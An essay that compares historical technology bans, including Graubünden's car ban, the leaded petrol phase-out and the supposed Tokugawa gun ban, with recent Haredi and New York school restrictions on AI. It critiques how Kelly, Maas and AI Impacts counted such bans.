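# Would a society ban an advanced technology that unsettles it? Past bans, how they worked, and the case of AI

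## What counts as removing a technology from use

Societies have sometimes forbidden their own members to use a technology that worked. The Swiss canton of Graubünden, a mountain region popular with summer visitors, kept motor cars off its roads from 1900 to 1925. Landwehr (2024), in *Graubünden*, reports that Rudolf Campell, a country doctor, remembered two farm horses pulling a car through the village of Celerina around the turn of the century. The driver was travelling from Austria to Italy and had learned at the border post in Martina that the canton allowed no cars, so he continued with horses pulling his. Campell's recollection was not published until 1968, but a photograph from 1909 shows horses pulling another car through Scuol.

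The engine worked, but the canton's government had decided that it did not want cars on the roads, and for a long time the voters agreed. People now ask a similar question about artificial intelligence (AI), which is whether a society would give up a working technology because it unsettles the way its members live. Some small societies are trying. *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* (Keene) describes a meeting in January 2026 at which leading rabbis of the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews, planned a fast day and a campaign against AI. In September 2026 the school districts of New York and Los Angeles, the two largest in the United States, announced that they would stop pupils from using generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes pictures on request, as Klein (2026) reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. To compare such cases, we first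 have to decide which events belong together. A car ban, an abandoned weapons project and a discontinued app are evidence of different things, even though each could be described as "stopping" a technology.

### Removal and its neighbours

Removal from use means ending, or sharply cutting, the use of a technology that works and that people have already begun to use. Gaudenz Issler, the first car owner in Graubünden, bought his car in 1897, three years before the canton banned cars, on condition that he could return it. He found the roads of Davos unfit for it and soon sent it back. The car did not work for his purposes, so his giving it up does not count as removal and shows little about whether people will give up a technology that works.

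Scholars were late to study how technologies end and have not agreed on terms for it. In the introduction to *Technologies in Decline* (2023), Koretsky, Stegmaier and their co-editors complain that researchers have paid far more attention to how technologies arise. In his own chapter, Stegmaier reserves "discontinuation" for an exit that somebody actively pursues and "destabilisation" for a more passive weakening. *Killing the coal*, a study of how coal energy ends, draws much the same contrast with the plainer terms "phasing out" and "fading out".

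An obsolete technology fades out without a ban. Typists, for example, switched to word processors because they preferred them to typewriters. Ordinary regulation is harder to distinguish from removal. *Killing the coal* uses a scale that runs from control through restriction and reduction to phase-out and ban, and no point on it cleanly separates the two. A workable test is whether ordinary users lose the thing they mainly used the technology for. By this test a speed limit is regulation, because drivers can still get to town under their cars' own power, which the driver at Celerina could not do.

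A moratorium is a halt declared to be temporary, with or without a stated end date. The term doesn't specify how much is halted. Haimson's petition to New York's mayor, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, asked for both a halt to new contracts for school products that use AI and a pause on the AI products that pupils were already using. Only the pause counts as removal from use, because refusing new contracts just keeps products out. The petition asked for two years, and the city settled on one. Toyama (2019) argued in *Bring on the Technology Bans* that bans on new digital technologies "need not be permanent or absolute". A ban without an end date may also end, as Graubünden's did.

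Non-development is a decision not to build or finish a technology, so nobody has to give up using it. The research group AI Impacts collects related cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from pursuing a technology but held back out of concern about the downsides for others. These cases are evidence about whether people can resist a profit, but much weaker evidence about whether they can give up a habit, because people don't form habits around a technology that nobody built.

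An internal ban is a prohibition that a community, an institution or a state imposes on its own members. The term excludes anything an outside power forces on a society. For example, Koretsky and his co-editors thought Russian aviation and information technology might decline under international sanctions. Such a decline would be evidence of the sanctioning states' reach, not of what Russians were willing to give up. An internal ban can apply to just a narrow group of members. In July 2019, Oakland, California, barred its municipal departments from using facial recognition but left everyone else in the city free to use it. A ban can also apply to people who have no say in it, such as schoolchildren.

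### Unsettling and harmful

Most research on deliberate removal concerns harmful things. Rinscheid (2021) defines phase-outs as interventions to end technologies, substances, processes or practices "that are considered harmful". Leaded petrol is a clear example.

In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a compound called tetraethyl lead improved engine performance, and by the 1970s almost all the petrol in the world contained it (Michigan Public, 2021). The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) report *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) links the lead to heart disease, stroke and cancer, and cites studies suggesting that it lowered children's IQ by 5 to 10 points. Governments removed it country by country. In a chapter of *Technologies in Decline*, Peter Newman dates the first step to 1972, when the US government required that unleaded petrol be available. Japan was the first country to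 complete its phase-out, in 1986. Australia finished in 2002, and Algeria was the last, in July 2021. UNEP says most high-income countries had prohibited leaded petrol by the 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with these dates; it may be counting countries that had so far required unleaded petrol only for new cars. UNEP estimates that the ban prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. UNEP led the campaign for the ban, so the figure is not independent, but there is little dispute that the ban prevents deaths.

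Lead's opponents objected that it poisoned people, not that it undermined anyone's authority or changed how families spent their evenings. Drivers lost almost nothing when it was removed, because refiners could raise the quality of petrol by other means, and better valves and pistons let old engines run without it. Even so, the removal took nearly fifty years. Newman blames the industry for much of the delay. Octel, which made the additive, told governments that unleaded petrol suited only cars with catalytic converters, the exhaust-cleaning devices that lead ruins. Aircraft in many parts of the world still burn leaded fuel. Good grounds and a cheap replacement evidently do not guarantee a quick removal, at least once refineries and engines have had half a century to adapt to a technology.

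A technology is unsettling when it disturbs people's roles, authority, habits or sense of what is normal, whether or not it injures anyone. This definition draws on the philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra's (2015) distinction between "hard" and "soft" impacts. An impact is hard when people can quantify it, agree that it is bad, and trace it directly to the technology. Lead in a child's blood is a hard impact. The worry that Facebook devalues friendship concerns a soft one, because there is no accepted measure of it, people disagree about whether the new sort of friendship is worse, and users bring about the result together with the software. *Risk and soft impacts* gives a purer example. In online discussions, people with coeliac disease, who must avoid gluten for life, rejected a future pill that promised to free them from the diet. They were concerned for their identity and for the values they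 had built into managing the illness.

AI troubles some rabbis in a similar way. Ynetnews' *NY rabbis sign statement against AI calling it 'abomination'* reports that the signatories feared people might take questions of religious law to AI instead of to their rabbis. Binyamin Chuta, a Haredi rabbi in Israel, told Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, that today's AI talks a lot of nonsense but will improve. He said that even an AI that never erred would be "a rabbi that gives permission for everything".

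His remark suggests a way to tell the two motives apart, which is to ask whether the objection would remain if engineers fixed every defect. Few people would have opposed a lead additive that poisoned nobody, but a flawless chatbot would worry Chuta more than the present ones do.

Real bans usually have motives on both sides of this test. Graubünden's government later explained its ban by the "real danger and severe annoyance" that foreign car owners caused to road traffic (quoted in Hofmann, *Als die Autos skifahren lernten*, 2018). Swissinfo's *The Swiss canton where cars had to be pulled by horses* adds that hauliers feared for their living, the canton had invested heavily in a railway, and farmers saw no reason to maintain roads that rich tourists covered in dust. Tarred roads and better brakes would have dealt with the danger but not with the threat to the hauliers' living. In *Mayor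 Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), the NYC Mayor's Office gave its reasons for the school moratorium as "student safety and real, human instruction". Better software might one day satisfy the wish for safety, but not the wish for a human teacher. New York City Public Schools also worries that pupils will skip thinking they need to do themselves. That worry falls somewhere between the two, because it is about harm if children learn measurably less and otherwise about what school is for.

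Swierstra himself calls this line largely rhetorical, a device that policymakers and companies use to choose what they will answer for, and he says it moves. Calling something "unnatural" once named a plain harm, but engineers now dismiss that complaint, while a lack of sustainability, which hardly anyone used to notice, has become a serious charge. The leaders of the Ger Hasidim, a strict Haredi group, called AI "a severe spiritual danger", and to them that is an injury like any other. "Unsettling" is therefore partly an outsider's word, and it describes a reason without ranking it below other reasons. Since pure cases are scarce, a ban counts as a response to unsettlement if objections that fixing the technology would not answer were a substantial reason for it, even if danger was also a reason.

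### The five parts of a ban

A reader learns very little from the word "ban" alone, because two bans on the same technology can differ greatly in who decides, what exactly is forbidden, who is exempt, how authorities find and punish breaches, and how the ban can end.

New York City's mayor and schools chancellor decided that students should not use AI until high school. The mayor says he does not use AI himself (Gioino, 2026, *Mamdani to New York City kids no AI until high school*). The people who impose a ban are often not the ones who lose by it, so a ban does not necessarily show what people are willing to give up themselves.

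A ban may forbid owning a technology, using it or making it. Graubünden forbade driving on its roads. Karl August Lingner, a German businessman who owned a castle in the canton, could keep a limousine there, but horses had to pull it from the cantonal border and he could start the engine only on his own land. The Ger leaders forbade some uses of AI and allowed others. Their followers may not converse freely with an AI model, even to earn a living, but they may make limited, filtered use of tools that produce only technical work. Neither authority restricted the makers, and a canton or a congregation has little power over manufacturers elsewhere.

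Exemptions often show what the objection is. MeriTalk reports that New York's teachers may still use approved AI tools to plan lessons, while pupils through eighth grade lose access to student-facing software, except for assistive uses. According to Israel National News, the Karlin-Stolin Hasidim bar teenagers from using AI on their own but let adults consult it briefly for specific, necessary information. Both authorities seem more concerned with protecting children's upbringing than with opposing the technology itself. Bans imposed because a technology causes harm can also have exemptions. The insecticide DDT, for example, is still used against insects that carry disease.

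How easily breaches can be found depends heavily on the technology. A car in 1900 was loud and had to use the road, so a border post could stop it before the driver broke any rule, and punishment was hardly ever an issue. Generative AI is built into other software, which is why Klein thinks a school ban is technically very difficult. Spiriton's colleagues at Shomrim, an Israeli investigative outlet, tried a public computer with a strict religious filter in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city, and within minutes got the chatbot to discuss theologies that deny God.

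A ban can end by a vote, by a new ruling, by expiry, or because people stop insisting on it. New York's ban runs for the 2026–27 school year and will lapse unless its supporters win a renewal. Rabbinic rulings can soften without a repeal. A man from a very strict Haredi community told Spiriton that one of its main rabbis had told a meeting that banning the internet was no longer possible and that they could only discuss how much of it to allow.

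### Four hard cases

A finished reactor that never starts, as in Austria, is the hardest case to classify. A state that forbids its own power company to run a completed plant has imposed an internal ban. But no household ever drew electricity from the reactor, so nobody had to stop using it. *Destabilisation and discontinuation of and by innovation* (2026) uses the term "nonstart" for innovations that never launch, and the reactor fits it. It belongs with non-development, but only just, because the builders had already spent the money and the plant was ready to run.

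A weapon that engineers design but no one builds is a fairly clear case of non-development, however good the design, because no army has trained with it or planned around it. If soldiers had carried the weapon for ten years before their government withdrew it, that would be removal.

Some communities allow a device at work and forbid it at home, as the Amish do with certain machines. Among the Haredim, a head of a religious academy similarly distinguished between using the internet to earn a living and using it for shopping. Such a rule counts as removal from the home if families had the device there and gave it up. If they never had it, they declined to adopt it, which is much easier. It is wrong to report either that such a community "banned the internet" or that it did not, because the ban covers only some uses.

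When a company withdraws its own product, users lose something that worked. This counts as removal from use only if they cannot get the same thing elsewhere, and often they can. Siemens sold its nuclear division, for example, and Stegmaier observes that nuclear technology ended at Siemens but continued elsewhere. Such a withdrawal is also not an internal ban, because a seller has no authority to decide for a society how its members will live. The users' reaction can show how much they mind the loss, but not whether they would have chosen it.

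## How many technologies have been banned, and for how long

Few people have tried to count such bans. Kevin Kelly, who helped launch *Wired* magazine, looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the last thousand years and reported the results in a blog post, *The Futility of Prohibition*. He counted cases in which a culture, a religious group or a nation had officially forbidden a specific technology, and left out bans by individuals and small localities. In his later book, *What Technology Wants*, he adds that he also left out technologies that people had simply ignored. He found about 40 cases. His examples of widely banned technologies include crossbows, cars, bathtubs, blood transfusions, television and the internet.

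Kelly concluded in the book that "technologies can be postponed but not stopped". He considers bans rare and hard to enforce, and thinks most last little longer than the technology would have taken to become obsolete anyway. He thinks bans have also become shorter, because technologies now replace one another faster. He points out that a technology banned in one place can thrive in another. When Florence forbade its bankers to use Arabic numerals in their accounts in 1299, the rest of Italy eagerly adopted them.

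The figure of 40 depends heavily on the rule used to count. That rule would exclude Oakland's limit on facial recognition and New York's school moratorium, and it might also exclude Graubünden's car ban, depending on whether a canton counts as a small locality. Kelly also mixes cases where a technology was removed from use with cases where it was kept out. For example, he includes the guild of scribes that delayed the introduction of printing into Paris, where nobody yet had a press.

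### Whether bans have become shorter

Kelly supports his claim about duration with a chart that plots the length of each ban against the year it began. He acknowledges that he included only bans that had ended. That choice produces part of the downward slope, because a recent ban could be included only if it was short.

How large the effect could be depends on when Kelly made the count. His post *The Futility of Prohibition* is undated, but the chart in the copy on his blog, The Technium, has the file name 200602011748, which reads as 1 February 2006. This is weak evidence, but the book repeats the count in 2010, so it cannot be much later, and a few years either way would not matter here.

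In a count made in 2006, a ban that began in 1950 can appear only if it lasted 56 years or less. A ban that began in 1600 can appear at any length up to 406 years. Suppose that bans never changed, and that in every century each ban had about a 1% chance of ending in any given year, which gives an average life of 100 years. Someone who counted only the finished bans in 2006 would then find the following:

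| Year the ban began | Longest duration that can appear | Share of bans that had ended by 2006 | Average duration of those that had ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 406 years | 98% | 93 years |
| 1800 | 206 years | 87% | 70 years |
| 1900 | 106 years | 65% | 44 years |
| 1950 | 56 years | 43% | 25 years |

The average falls by almost three quarters, even though the bans themselves are no different. The 1% figure is invented, and the distortion is much smaller if bans usually end within a decade or two. Bans may have become shorter, but Kelly's chart cannot show that they have. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, so they record that those patients survived at least until then. To do the same for bans, Kelly would have had to list those still in force.

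Some well-known bans cannot appear on Kelly's chart because they are still in force. A religious group's rules meet his test, and by his own account the Amish had spent a hundred years debating cars, electricity and telephones. They still restrict all three. The United States banned DDT in 1972 and has kept the ban. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975. It has no enforcement body and the Soviet Union secretly broke it, but Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks a strong taboo and general political agreement have helped limit the spread of these weapons, at least for now. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. Sandberg attributes the success of that ban to very low demand, and it is a case of non-development, because nobody had been cloning people. Mackinac Island in Michigan has kept cars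 off its roads for more than a century, but Kelly would have excluded so small a place even if its ban had ended.

The chart's slope also depends on a few very long bans from long ago. Kelly says that only a handful of bans lasted several hundred years, and he names three: guns in Japan, exploration ships in Ming China and silk spinning in Italy. Other early bans on his list were short. He says the Church's crossbow ban of 1139 lasted 50 years and the Paris scribes delayed printing for only 20. Canada's margarine ban, which Sandberg attributes largely to dairy industry lobbying, lasted longer than either, from 1886 to 1949. Short early bans are also the most likely to be missing from the chart, because a two-year ban from 1250 has probably left no trace, while one from 1990 would be easy to find.

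Kelly's claim that bans only postpone a technology is harder to test, because it is not clear what evidence would refute it. Any ban that has ended was a postponement by definition, and anyone can call a ban still in force an unfinished postponement. At the launch of his book, in a talk published as Kelly and Myers (2010), *What Technology Wants*, he said that very few technologies ever go extinct, and that anyone who wanted to live like a caveman could fly to Brazil and start within 30 hours. That may well be true, but a society can stop using a technology without making it extinct. Graubünden kept cars off its roads for 25 years while the rest of the world built millions of them. If most bans last about as long as the technology stays current, as Kelly believes, some societies have gone without a technology for most of its useful life, which the people who imposed those bans might reasonably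 call a success.

### Disputed durations

The trend depends heavily on a few long bans, so the accuracy of their dates matters. In the blog post, Kelly says that Japan outlawed the gun for a century. In the book, which repeats the count of 40 and most of the wording, he says three centuries. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, gives 250 years in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Historians of Japan deny that the Japanese gave up guns at all, which would mean that guns were out of use for zero years.

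The Chinese case is not much firmer. Sandberg dates the sea bans from 1371 to 1727 but calls their content, actual length and effect "highly debatable". Officials meant them to stop piracy and insurrection, but their purpose and strictness changed between dynasties, so it is unclear for how many of those years they prohibited a type of ship. Sandberg has the same doubts about the Ottoman ban on printing, another common example. He says the evidence for a comprehensive ban is scant and the story may be a European way of explaining the empire's supposed backwardness. His starting date of 1423 is probably a mistake, since it is about thirty years before Gutenberg's Bible.

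Even a correct date shows only how long a rule stood. Kelly concedes that it is much harder to determine whether bans worked than how long they lasted. He quotes the historian David Bachrach, who found that the medieval bans on the crossbow "were not at all effective" and that it remained the dominant hand-held missile weapon. Kelly's figure for the crossbow ban is 50 years, but the time people actually went without the weapon would be at or near zero.

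### Technologies that nobody built

Maas has collected far more cases than Kelly. He looks for "restraint", which he defines as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. In comments on an online forum, he said his longlist had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more investigation. It includes his subjective rating of how strong the restraint was in each case. The list covers restraint that an actor chose alone, agreed with others or had imposed on it from outside, so some entries are not internal bans.

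The difference between 160 and 40 comes largely from what Maas counts. Most of the examples in his Verfassungsblog essay never reached ordinary users. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, an early version of an internet. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Other examples involve no decision to hold back. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle because nobody had thought of it, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

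Of the essay's examples, only Japan's ban on guns clearly prohibited something people already used. The ban on military weather control comes close, since the United States tried seeding clouds during the Vietnam War and later accepted a treaty against the practice. But Sandberg describes the technology as limited and unreliable, so the military gave up very little.

Most cases on the list are therefore ones of non-development, which is easier than removal because nobody has to give up a habit. It may also be easier because, as Sandberg says, research and commercialisation are more sensitive to bans than technologies themselves. Researchers mostly work in the open, for institutions that try to obey the law and depend on society for money and prestige, and businesses avoid legal uncertainty. Someone who already has the device at home faces much less of this pressure.

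Maas thinks that even 160 may be too low. Historians can count only documented cases, and a proposal that officials dropped may have left no public record. When a technology is absent today, people have little reason to suspect that anyone ever considered it, whereas they easily remember failures of arms control because the weapons exist. This is a good argument about technologies that were never developed. It is much weaker for technologies that were in use and then banned, because they had owners, sellers and critics who wrote things down. Graubünden's ban left a law, a photograph of horses pulling a car and a doctor's recollections. Historians could easily overlook a brief ban in a small town, but probably not one that took a working technology away from a whole nation.

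One objection to Maas's list is that engineers and governments dropped many of these projects because they did not work or cost too much, which does not show restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring, but the poor range of early batteries seems at least as good an explanation.

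Maas accepts that in some cases the people in charge believed, rightly or wrongly, that the technology was not viable, was too expensive or duplicated something they already had. But he argues that observers reach for this explanation too readily because they assume that any state would have raced for a weapon it thought it could build. In other cases he finds that political instability, infighting or diplomatic haggling ended the project, and in "a few cases" he finds genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. This shows that impracticality is not the only thing that stops a technology. However, he finds such concern in far fewer than 160 cases, and his findings don't show how often it stops a technology.

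### Gains that someone turned down

AI Impacts tries to deal with this objection by counting only cases in which somebody turned down a large gain for the sake of others. Its researchers must also record how much value the actor gave up and what caused the resistance. This work is slow, and in October 2023 AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three cases that the group had investigated and eleven that it considered plausible but had not examined.

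The largest of the three is geoengineering, here meaning spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year directly and bring global benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Most climate scientists oppose the research and some environmental groups campaign against particular experiments, so nobody has done enough research to know whether the risks are small. Another case is the vaccine challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that not using such trials against COVID-19 led to the loss of $1–10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives. It also estimates that the countries that turned down nuclear power lose $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.

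Among these cases, only nuclear power involves removing a technology from use, because some countries decided to close operating plants. Geoengineering is a case of non-development. Challenge trials are rare but have not stopped. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) counts at least 60 worldwide between 1970 and 2018.

Korzekwa also says he mainly doubts whether anybody in these cases was really tempted. The benefits to the world were enormous, but it is unclear who could have profited from them. A company that brought a vaccine out two months early would have saved many lives without necessarily selling more doses. He therefore can't say whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion. If nobody could have made the larger sum, we can learn less from these cases about people's willingness to turn down a large gain.

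All three cases continue today, and AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* cites them as long-term pauses achieved by existing institutions. Kelly charted only bans that had ended, whereas AI Impacts has investigated only restraint that still holds. Someone who read only one of the two would conclude either that bans always fail or that they last, and neither collection can be used to estimate how long bans typically last.

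### The counts as a base rate

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the share of relevant occasions on which something happened. To calculate one here, we would divide the number of bans by the number of times a society had a working technology that unsettled it and could have banned it. None of these collections includes a count of those occasions. Kelly's 40 bans might have come from 60 serious attempts or from 6,000. His inference from the small total that it is "very hard to say no to technology" holds only if societies often tried to say no and failed. If a country never wanted to ban the sewing machine, its lack of a ban is no evidence of how hard one would have been to impose. A count of official prohibitions also leaves out failed attempts, such as the numerous bills in the US Congress to outlaw phonographs, gramophones and video recorders that Sandberg mentions.

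The claim that bans are rare holds despite most of these problems. Even if Kelly missed four cases for every one he found, 200 bans by nations and religious groups in a thousand years would be very few compared with the number of technologies that people adopted without a ban. A large-scale ban is therefore very unlikely for a technology picked at random. It must be more likely for a technology that already faces organised opposition, as AI does among the Haredim and in some school districts, but nobody has measured the rate for such technologies.

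Comparing technologies that are alike in the ways that matter to a ban is more informative. In Sandberg's examples, bans could work when the technology needed large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people wanted it, or when a single authority made and enforced the decision. They tended to fail when people could develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives to have it were strong, or when many parties were involved. None of the bans he examined worked perfectly. These patterns come from a couple of dozen cases that he chose himself, so they are rough guides, and they can't be used to predict how long a ban will last. The records support only a range, from bans that ended within about twenty years to some Amish bans that have lasted around a century.

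## Bans by rulers and guilds

Several of the bans in Kelly's and Sandberg's collections, such as Canada's ban on margarine, protected people who stood to lose from a new technology. Such a group can get a ban if it holds power or can persuade a ruler to act for it. The ban will probably last as long as the group can catch and punish violators and no rival beyond its reach grows richer or stronger by using the technology.

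Two famous stories that seem to fit this description, Japan's return from guns to swords and the Ottoman sultans' ban on printing, are both doubtful. The evidence is stronger for some less famous bans on textile machines.

### The story that Japan gave up the gun

The Japanese story comes mainly from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought two matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and a local lord bought them. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a review of the book, says that by 1575 a single army could bring 10,000 gunners to a battle, though some historians now think there were fewer. About twenty years later, the Japanese could land 40,000 gunners in Korea. The Tokugawa family then ended the civil wars and ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867 through a military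 government, the shogunate. Perrin argued that under the Tokugawa the Japanese went back to swords, bows and spears, and that the country had almost no guns for over 200 years after 1637.

Perrin gave several reasons why Japan turned away from guns. The samurai, Japan's warrior class, spent years mastering the sword and resented that a peasant with a little training could now shoot them dead. Watt thought this resentment was probably the main cause. An essay on the Nippon Foundation's website lists three other reasons from Perrin's book: the Japanese wanted to restore a code of ethics that guns had destroyed, foreigners already thought Japan too strong to invade, and the Japanese despised a Western culture that they associated with guns, Christianity and commerce. Perrin also thought they found swordplay more beautiful than shooting.

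In Perrin's account, the shogunate slowly and quietly took control of gun-making and then allowed very little of it. Kirkus Reviews (1979) noted that even in this account nobody ever officially prohibited guns, so later writers who say that Japan "outlawed" them go further than Perrin did.

Perrin had served in the Korean War, and he hoped the Japanese example would encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons. This helps explain why a short book about matchlocks found so many readers who did not study Japan. Watt accepted the history but did not think that an oddity from a feudal, closed country during a long peace could prove that people can control technology in general.

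### The guns in the villages

Japanese historians also rejected Perrin's history. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) brings together the work of Manabu Tsukamoto, Hisashi Fujiki and Kouichi Takei, who have published in Japanese since the 1980s. They used the records of the domains, the territories that lords governed under the shogunate, and found guns all over the countryside. The American historian David Howell reached a similar conclusion, but most English-language writers on gun control kept citing Perrin.

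These are some of the counts that Enomoto reports:

| Area | Year | Guns that villagers held | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto, surveyed parts | 1634 | 1,630 | |
| Kumamoto, surveyed parts | 1641 | 2,173 | |
| Matsumoto | 1687 | over 1,000 | the domain's warriors held 200 |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1745 | 436 | 955 households |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1836 | 586 | |

In Matsumoto, villagers had at least five times as many guns as the warriors who were supposed to have disarmed them. In Shiiba, there was almost one gun for every two households. Local counts like these can't give a national total. One estimate is that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation during the Tokugawa period, but it is based on the number of samurai, so the real figure could be much higher.

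The years just after 1637 fit Perrin's account especially badly. That year, thousands of villagers in the Shimabara and Karatsu domains rose against their lords in what is usually called the Shimabara or Amakusa uprising. After their defeat, the lord of Karatsu took 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory. The shogunate removed him for failing to prevent the uprising, and in 1639 his successor gave the guns back. A government that wanted to rid the country of guns would probably not have let its own appointee return them to people who had just used them in a rebellion. Gun-making also continued, and the gunsmiths of Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653.

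Writers who follow Perrin often trace Japan's disarmament to the Sword Hunt of 1588, when Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who unified the country before the Tokugawa, ordered villagers to hand over their weapons. The first article of his ordinance listed firearms, but the second mentioned only swords and short swords. Enomoto says officials mostly enforced the ordinance against villagers who wore swords in public, because Hideyoshi wanted people to be able to see who was a warrior and who wasn't. Even in three areas near his own castle, he seems to have forbidden people to fire guns but not to keep them. Some lords did the opposite of disarming villagers. In 1633 the lord of Kumamoto ordered ordinary villagers to carry short swords and fined those who didn't.

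### What the shogunate controlled

The shogunate did restrict guns, beginning with the people who made them. From 1607 it closely supervised the gunsmiths of Nagahama, one of the largest gunmaking centres. They had to clear orders with the government, and officials warned them not to travel to other provinces or share their methods. The shogunate later paid them a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that they would not need other customers. It worried mainly about the lords, many of whom had fought against the Tokugawa and could have started another civil war. Guards at checkpoints on the roads into Edo, the shogun's capital, searched for guns coming in and for lords' wives trying to leave, because the wives were kept there as hostages.

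These controls were imperfect. *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a guide from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), describes how the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo, the gunsmiths' town at Nagahama, to learn the trade. He then set up a hidden gun works in his territory, and it survived for generations.

Historians disagree about how much the controls mattered, and the blogger lupusyonderboy quotes several of them in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*. Conrad Totman wrote that "guns went out of style because war ended", and Peter Lorge likewise thinks peace made them irrelevant. Alexander Astroth replies that the shogunate deliberately ended gun-making and innovation.

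Gun production in Sakai does not fit either explanation very well. Japan had been at peace since 1615, apart from the uprising of 1637, yet production peaked almost forty years after that peace began. It also rose for decades after the shogunate first restricted manufacture. The sharpest declines came around 1670 and around 1700, after the government had tightened its rules on rural gun ownership. By then Sakai's smiths were making about 500 guns a year at most. The drop in permitted buyers seems to explain at least part of the decline, although village smiths and illegal sellers met some of the demand that the official makers could not.

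Those ownership rules began as regional measures. In 1657 the shogunate restricted guns in the Kantō, the region around Edo, to hunting in the mountains and protecting crops, and in 1661 it ordered lords and magistrates there to license hunters. In the 1680s Tsunayoshi, the fifth Tokugawa shogun, extended such controls to the whole country. Hunters could own their guns, but a farmer's gun nominally belonged to his lord, who lent it to him for a season or a year and gave him a wooden tag as a licence.

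Villagers did most of the daily policing. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year. His neighbours judged him selfish, refused, and gave the gun to someone they trusted more. Villagers also sealed guns that nobody was using and had to tell the domain when a gun needed repair. Enomoto compares these practices with modern background checks and safe storage.

Many people did lose guns under this system. In a survey of Matsumoto, probably the one of 1687, officials inspected 1,040 village guns. They classed 439 as guns for scaring animals, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence, and confiscated the other 500. In the domains of Owari and Kishū, officials confiscated slightly more guns than they licensed. The Japanese never gave up the gun, as Enomoto says, but in these three places officials took away about half of the guns they found.

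### Why guns became farm tools

Wild boar and deer ate crops, and the problem grew as farmers cleared fields closer to the forest. Guns were the obvious remedy, and after 1657 protecting crops was one of the few lawful reasons to have one. Officials expected farmers to scare animals off with blank shots and generally reserved live ammunition for licensed hunters. The shogun Yoshimune relaxed this rule in the 1720s, and the number of guns in the countryside grew again.

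In 1610 Japan's shogunate forbade villagers to use guns, bows or spears in disputes over land and water, and threatened to wipe out any village that did. Enomoto reports that some villages with hundreds of weapons kept the peace because they feared this punishment. Villagers also had less need to defend themselves once the domains dealt with bandits and aggressive neighbours.

Lords held back too, so fear does not explain everything. The historians Enomoto cites say that lords and villagers informally agreed not to shoot at each other. Villagers usually protested to get lower taxes, not to overthrow anyone. They brought guns to protests but fired them only as signals. A lord who shot at his own villagers risked losing legitimacy in their eyes. The 1637 uprising, in which both sides shot to kill, was a rare exception.

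The samurai kept their guns and treated marksmanship as an art. Between 1608 and 1621, eight schools of marksmanship produced 72 scrolls on the subject. From 1620 the shogun's New Year ceremonies included a gun salute, and lords paraded their guns on the road to Edo. Perrin was probably right that many samurai had disliked guns on the battlefield, where a common soldier could use one as well as they could. But they still took up the gun when they could present shooting as a difficult skill that belonged to their class.

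This division broke down in the nineteenth century. As more people lost their land, some joined armed gangs that extorted money and food from villages. The shogunate, also worried about the number of hidden guns, sent inspectors through the Kantō in 1838 and 1839 and promised not to punish owners who registered their guns. In the village of Sanbagawa a first count found 94 guns, and local officials found six more when they counted again. From the 1840s villagers increasingly saw their guns as weapons against people. Officials had once forbidden villagers to use guns this way, but now encouraged villages to form armed patrols. In 1864 Sanbagawa promised the authorities two hunters and twelve other gun owners for a military call-up.

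The shogunate was also rearming by then. Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, traces the change to the Opium War of 1839–42, in which Britain defeated China. Japanese experts then began to teach Western gunnery. An American naval squadron arrived in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports, and by 1855 the shogunate was planning to make 10,000 guns at a new armoury. Between 1862 and 1867 it converted its own troops into rifle units, in which about half the men were conscripts. In 1865 the lord of Satsuma watched a shooting contest. Experts with matchlocks mostly missed a metal target at two hundred yards, and their few hits barely marked it. An eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loading rifle put every bullet halfway into the metal.

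### What is left of the Japanese example

Tokugawa Japan is a better example of gun licensing than of a gun ban. Most of its rules regulated guns, and a licensed farmer could still use one to protect his crops. The period's main achievement was that villagers and lords, who had plenty of guns, rarely shot each other for two centuries. This may be more useful than Perrin's story to anyone who wants to control a dangerous technology, because nobody had to make the technology disappear.

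Gun development also stopped. The Japanese had known of flintlocks, which need no burning cord, since 1643, but they kept using matchlocks into the nineteenth century. Peace and regulation had left gunsmiths few customers who would pay for something better. This part of the case fits the idea of a ban that lasts until a rival appears. The shogunate could rely on old guns while its lords were obedient and foreigners stayed away, and it abandoned that policy within a few years of seeing what Western weapons could do.

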